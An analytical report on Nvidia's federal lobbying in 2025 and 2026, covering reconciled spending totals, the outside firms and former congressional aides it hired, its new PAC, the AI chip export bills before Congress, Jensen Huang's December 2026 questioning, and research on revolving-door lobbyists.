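OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Nvidia's share cannot be worked out from earlier figures because the sources differ on the second quarter. POGO reports a 22 per cent rise, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in The Next Web's article add up to $4.42 million. POGO may be adding the outside firms' reports to the companies' own.

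The totals may also omit some of what Nvidia spent lobbying officials below the top of the Commerce Department. Nvidia calculates the totals under the tax code's definition of lobbying, as the LDA allows, and that definition covers fewer executive-branch officials than the LDA's own.

### Why the published totals for 2025 differ

At least four figures for Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 are in circulation, and three of them are easy to reconcile.

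The lowest figure, $3.46 million, is the sum of the first three quarters of 2025. Legis1 called it the full-year total before the year was over. ICCR (2026), a shareholder coalition that published a resolution asking Nvidia to disclose more, labelled it correctly. Adding the fourth-quarter amount from Nvidia's original January 2026 report gives Bloomberg's $4.9 million.

Revolving Door Project's figure of $4.97 million reflects later corrections. Quiver Quantitative recorded that Nvidia raised its fourth-quarter figure by $20,000. The other $50,000 probably comes from an amended third-quarter report, which would bring that quarter's figure to about $1.95 million. Congress.wiki, which republishes lobbying records, listed the amendment in May 2026 but not in early April.

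The outlier is the "nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort" in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published on 1 December 2026. CBS reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run the effort, partly through the SIA, on whose board he sits. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, compared the claim with the disclosures and could not account for $3.7 million of it. That figure matches what remains after subtracting Nvidia's $4.97 million and the $1.82 million that the SIA spent in 2025.

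Even that sum overstates Nvidia's spending, because it includes other members' money and counts the lobbying share of Nvidia's dues twice. Until someone explains the remaining $3.7 million, $4.97 million is the best figure for what Nvidia spent in 2025.

Smaller discrepancies in lobbying totals often come from outside firms' fees. Legis1 put Nvidia's lobbying spending at more than $1.7 million for the first half of 2025, while Nvidia's own two reports add up to $1.56 million. The Nickles Group, which had worked for Nvidia since 2023, reported $320,000 over four filings, according to Congress.wiki, an average of $80,000 a quarter. Adding two quarters at that rate would bring the sum to $1.72 million, but Nvidia's total should already have included those fees.

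### The outside firms hired in 2025

Nvidia hired three more firms in 2025: the Vogel Group on 5 August, BGR Government Affairs on 14 August, and Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck. They gave the company access to more former congressional aides than it had on its own staff.

Brownstein assigned ten lobbyists, according to Legis1. Three had been aides to senior members of Congress. Nadeam Elshami was chief of staff to Nancy Pelosi when she was House minority leader, John Reising was deputy chief of staff to a Republican majority leader, and Alice Lugo was chief counsel to Senator Bob Menendez.

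A fourth, Ed Royce, was a member of Congress rather than an aide. Legis1 only presumed that the Edward Randall Royce in the registration was the former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but the full name matches, and Royce joined Brownstein in 2019 after leaving the House. He chaired the committee from 2013 and sponsored the House bill that became the Export Control Reform Act. He was therefore Nvidia's closest link to the writing of that law, though he worked at an outside firm. A former chairman can also get meetings with members on his own, which few former aides can do.

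BGR's team was smaller and came mostly from members' personal offices. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, for which it charged $120,000, BGR Government Affairs (2026) named five lobbyists. Four had been congressional aides:

- Erskine Wells, deputy chief of staff to Senator Roger Wicker and chief of staff to Representative Steven Palazzo;
- Joseph Lai, Wicker's legislative director, who also worked for two other senators and in the White House;
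- Steven Pfrang, chief of staff to Representative Darin LaHood;
- Justin Rzepka, a legislative aide to Senator John Ensign.

The fifth, Dan Greenwood, had dealt with Congress on behalf of the White House, the National Security Council and the Marine Corps. The two Wicker aides may have been especially useful to Nvidia because Wicker became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the NDAA, in January 2025. LaHood was one of the original members of the Select Committee on China. BGR has many clients and did not assemble this group for Nvidia, so the company did not necessarily choose each of them.

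The Vogel Group's registration listed two former aides, Alex Vogel and Stephen Borg. Its first quarterly report (The Vogel Group, 2025) reveals almost nothing about the firm's work. The report discloses $40,000 in fees and lists the subject as defence, although the firm had registered to lobby on trade and the computer industry. The description ends with a note that no legislation was pending "in 2025 Q1", two quarters before the period the report covers. The firm seems to have copied this note from Nvidia's own first-quarter report, which has an entry with matching wording.

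Nvidia's earlier outside lobbyists also included former aides. ProPublica lists one who had worked for Klobuchar in 2006 and 2007 and another who had been a staff assistant to Representative Tom Price. The three firms Nvidia added in 2025 supplied at least nine former congressional aides and one former member of Congress. BGR and Vogel reported contacting only the House and Senate, whereas Nvidia's own staff also lobbied the executive branch. No contract with a known fee exceeded $120,000 a quarter, so Nvidia probably spent most of its lobbying money on its own operation and its trade associations.

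### Bruce Andrews and the political action committee

In June 2026 Nvidia put a more senior figure, Bruce Andrews, in charge of government affairs. He would be chief external affairs officer and report to Teter, according to Cherney's *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs* (Reuters, 11 June). Andrews had run government affairs at Intel under its former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger. He almost certainly worked there with Shahoulian, who moved to Nvidia first.

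Andrews had also worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *Nvidia Strengthens Government Ties with Strategic Hire* (Miller, 2026). That committee does not lead on export controls, however, and he had left the job more than a decade earlier. His later post as deputy secretary of commerce under President Obama is more closely connected with Nvidia's business, because it made him the second-ranking official in the department that contains BIS. At Intel he led lobbying during the rollout of the CHIPS Act, which the same department administers. Because he had served under a Democratic president, his value to Nvidia in 2026 was probably his knowledge of the department and Congress more than any friendship with the officials then in charge.

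If Andrews directs the lobbyists and speaks to few officials himself, he can stay below the 20 per cent threshold and does not have to appear in Nvidia's filings. The same threshold may explain why Teter was not among the five lobbyists in the report for the first quarter of 2026.

Nvidia then formed a federal political action committee, Lee (2026) reported on 28 August in *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*. US law forbids corporations to give their own money to candidates for Congress, but they may run committees that collect voluntary donations from employees and pass them on. TechRadar's *Nvidia looks to set up an employee-funded political action committee* described Nvidia's committee as employee-funded. The company told employees that Congress's decisions over the coming years could have substantial consequences for the AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia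 gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*.

The committee gives Nvidia's lobbyists another reason to meet members, often at fundraising events. Its activity is also easier to trace than lobbying, because it must report each candidate it supports to the Federal Election Commission.

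## December 2025 to December 2026: chip bills, investigations and what the hires achieved

Congress made its first big decision about Nvidia's chips in December 2025, when the company's former congressional aides had been on its staff for only a few months. The decision favoured Nvidia. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to include stricter limits on the company's sales in the next defence act.

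### Four chip bills

| Bill | What it would do | Nvidia's position | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip makers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes | Opposed it publicly | Left out of the defence act for 2026 and apparently not among the bills chosen for the 2027 act |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify where exported AI chips are | Told a sponsor privately that it could comply | Leaders have agreed to add it to the 2027 act; not yet law |
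| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months | Lobbied the administration to remove or soften it | Leaders have agreed to add it to the 2027 act; not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to foreign customers who use controlled chips over the internet | Disclosed lobbying on it, but not which side it took | Passed the House in January 2026; not yet law |

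Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025 Brody and Areas Munhoz of Punchbowl News reported that it was in the Senate's version of the defence bill. Many in the industry saw the act as Congress's response to the administration's looser export policy, but Banks denied that he was challenging President Trump.

Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year, according to *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*, a press article reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The company attacked the GAIN AI Act, a Republican proposal, as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". The Senate still included the act in the defence bill it passed in October. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on 3 December that negotiators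 from the two chambers had kept it out of the final version.

As chairman of the Armed Services Committee, Senator Roger Wicker was one of the lead negotiators. Two of his former aides were lobbying for Nvidia at BGR, the outside firm it had hired in August. They had a closer connection to the decision than any of Nvidia's own employees did. BGR disclosed contacting the Senate that quarter but did not name the offices. Other explanations for the result are also plausible. The White House opposed the bill, and Huang met both Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on the day Bloomberg Law published its report.

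### The defence act for 2027

In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the next defence bill. They appear to be the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act (a bill on chip-making equipment), because the South China Morning Post indexed the story under those names. If so, the original package did not include the Remote Access Security Act.

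By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to strip out or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The companies evidently thought the White House could still change the bill.

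Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. On 3 December he signalled support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the bill. By 5 December the leaders had not released the final text, and Congress had not voted on it.

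Nvidia's lobbying operation was at least as strong in 2026 as in 2025. The company spent twice as much on lobbying in the second quarter as it had a year earlier, and it had since hired Bruce Andrews to run government affairs. But political conditions had changed. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) linked the bills' improved prospects to allegations of Chinese espionage around the company. The contrast between the two years suggests that Nvidia's lobbyists could not stop a bill that congressional leaders wanted. They may still have delayed or softened the measures, but finding out would require at least comparing the drafts with the final text.

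### What the aides worked on

NVIDIA's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 lists the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and Remote Access Security Acts, along with the 2027 defence bill. The whole team, including the four former aides, formally worked on all of them, but the report does not show who met a sponsor, suggested an amendment or decided which bill to fight hardest.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-sponsored the Chip Security Act. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the bill's safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request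 for comment.

Nvidia's trade association, the SIA, had taken a very different position in March 2026, when it opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the SIA represents many companies and Nvidia may be better able to comply than others. But a lawmaker who heard only from the SIA would have been more pessimistic about the technology than Foster was.

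Foster did not identify the representatives, who could have been former aides, engineers or both. In-house lobbyists routinely prepare such meetings, but Foster wanted an engineer's answer.

### Huang, Teter and the SIA

Brody and Areas Munhoz called Huang himself Nvidia's "most prominent lobbyist". They credited the company with persuading the administration to reverse its stance on the H20, and described the White House adviser David Sacks as the industry's most influential advocate inside government. Huang also dealt personally with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and often stayed with lawmakers until they ran out of questions. A chief executive with that access may still need a former aide to tell him which members are undecided and what worries them, even if he does not need one to get a meeting.

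Jensen Huang's relationship with Trump was probably closer than any lobbyist's. In November 2026, after Huang resigned, Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened to restore him as chief executive, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Has Hired Many Lobbyists to Help Prep* (2026).

Three sources told CBS News that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Teter came to Nvidia from private legal practice, not from Congress. He oversees the government affairs team from the company's California headquarters, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). If the sources are right, Nvidia's most frequent contact with the Commerce Department, which issues export licences, was through someone who is not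 on the company's list of lobbyists.

Teter also had influence through his seat on the SIA's board. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS investigation, reports that one unnamed former SIA official said Teter had co-opted the association to fight stricter controls on sales to China. The association had its own reasons to oppose the controls, because other members also sell to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spoke on the record, said only that the SIA had been "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls."

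Most of the $10.5 million that CBS gave as the cost of the lobbying effort was not the SIA's money, and the figure is too high for 2025 alone. One possible explanation is that it covers January 2025 to about the middle of 2026. Nvidia's reported spending for the first half of 2026 would then account for $2.54 million of the unexplained $3.7 million, and the SIA's own spending in those months could account for the rest.

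Turner also puts Nvidia's lobbying staff at 34 in 2025, up from four in 2022. The company had only five registered in-house lobbyists in early 2026, so the count almost certainly includes people at outside firms, many of whom have other clients.

### The December 2026 questioning

On 1 December, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China questioned Huang under oath behind closed doors. Lawmakers wanted to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. They also wanted to know whether Huang had endangered national security through his relationship with a customer's former executive, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Only the committees' chairmen, their senior Democrats and some staff attended, according to *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026). Foreign Affairs Chairman Brian Mast said Huang had agreed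 to that format.

The interview lasted 12 hours. Huang insisted that Nvidia had complied with export law and had not knowingly diverted chips to China, but he often said he did not know or could not recall, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Mast accused him of "willful blindness" to the risks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee, said Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit".

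Teter was interviewed the next day about Nvidia's compliance with the export rules, according to Political Wire's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Arrives to Testify On Capitol Hill* (2026). A Republican chairman said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. On 3 December, the day Scott endorsed the chip measures, Huang testified in public before Scott's committee. The House Intelligence Committee, which had withdrawn from the joint interview, scheduled a classified hearing with him for 10 December, according to Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Expected to Testify for Third Time* (2026). Lutnick was also due to answer senators' questions about the China sales, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

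Huang had never testified publicly before Congress. To prepare, he enlisted several firms, including some with close ties to the Democrats who were about to take control of Congress, according to the Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire. Former committee aides are well suited to this work because they have written questions for witnesses themselves. Their involvement may never become public, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not treat testimony to a committee as a lobbying contact, and a firm that only coaches a witness may therefore have nothing to report.

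Michael McCaul, the former Foreign Affairs chairman, called Huang's alleged actions "borderline espionage" and said Trump's push to reinstate him was a national security risk, according to Stanciuc. Zach Isakowitz, one of Nvidia's lobbyists, was McCaul's legislative director until October 2023.

McCaul's remark shows that employing his former aide did not win Nvidia his public support, or even his silence. It does not show whether he and Isakowitz still talk, or whether people Isakowitz knew in the House return his calls. A personal tie may also matter more on a technical amendment that gets little attention than in a scandal on national television. McCaul had less reason than most members to hold back, because he did not run for re-election and will leave the House in January 2027.

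### What studies of former aides have found

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines what such ties are worth, using disclosure filings from 1998 to 2008. It compares the estimated revenue of each lobbyist who had once worked for a senator before and after that senator left office. A former aide keeps their knowledge of policy and procedure when the senator leaves, so a sudden fall in revenue would suggest that clients had been paying for the connection. Revenue fell by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist, and the fall was larger when the senator had more seniority or sat on more powerful committees.

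Connections to other staff are valuable too. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), Joshua McCrain traced the careers of aides who became lobbyists and measured how many former colleagues they had in Congress. Lobbyists whose networks were one standard deviation larger earned about 18 per cent more revenue in their first year. The larger networks may not have caused the higher revenue, since sociable or talented aides may both make more contacts and attract more clients. Still, the correlation suggests why a lobbyist could stay useful after losing touch with a former boss.

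Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014) tested the rival explanation, expertise, in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* They found that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up that committee's issues. A lobbyist who sold only subject knowledge would have less reason to switch. Lobbyists did earn a premium for expertise, but they earned a considerably larger one for connections.

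These results cannot be applied directly to Nvidia's in-house lobbyists, who bring in no fees, because the studies rely on the fees that clients pay to lobbying firms. McCaul's departure is the kind of event that Blanes i Vidal and his colleagues studied, but no filing will show whether it makes Isakowitz less valuable to Nvidia. Another Nvidia lobbyist, Stewart Barber, had worked for Senator Saxby Chambliss, who left office in January 2015, a decade before the company began to build its team. Nvidia presumably hired her for other reasons, most obviously her later work in the first Trump administration and the chip industry.

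Revenue is also a poor measure of influence on policy. Clients may pay for access that changes nothing, or for early warning of a bill they cannot stop. These studies concern connections in Congress, but the executive branch made the main decisions on the H20 and H200. To estimate the effect of Nvidia's hires, a researcher would need many comparable companies and decisions, or records of who asked for what and how officials responded.

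### Privileged access and future jobs

One of critics' two main concerns about the revolving door is that companies can buy access that other people cannot get. Senator Elizabeth Warren has made a broader version of this complaint about Nvidia, warning that corporate profit could override national security, according to Mills. But she directed it at Huang rather than at former congressional staff, and asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

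The other concern is that aides still in Congress who hope for lobbying jobs have a reason to please future employers. *Exit Strategy* (2020), by Michael Shepherd and Hye Young You, linked congressional staff records to later lobbying careers and compared members' offices by how many future lobbyists they employed. Offices with more future lobbyists were more productive in passing legislation, especially in those aides' final terms. They also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, the subjects lobbying clients cared about most, and gave lobbying firms more access.

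These findings do not imply that the aides did anything improper. An ambitious aide may work harder on subjects where good work will get noticed, and a member may welcome the results. Isakowitz's work on the CHIPS Act before he joined the SIA fits the pattern, but he was legislative director to McCaul, a lead sponsor of the bill, so helping to pass it was his job.

The usual defence of the practice is that lawmakers need information and companies have it. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help members who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafting and political intelligence that a small congressional staff has no time to produce. On this view, a former aide is useful because they know what a member's office needs and can supply it in a usable form. The argument fits chip controls well, since few congressional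 staff can judge alone whether a processor can reliably report its location.

Foster's experience partly supports that defence. Nvidia gave him a useful answer to a question that mattered for his bill, but it did so in private, with nothing in writing, while the SIA was telling Congress that the same requirement might be infeasible. Only a lawmaker with access to the company heard the answer. The defence also fits Nvidia's former congressional aides less well than its engineers. Before joining the industry, David Shahoulian had specialised in immigration and Flynn Rico-Johnson mainly in telecommunications. Their most obvious expertise was in how Congress and the agencies work, which is hard to separate from knowing the people who work there.
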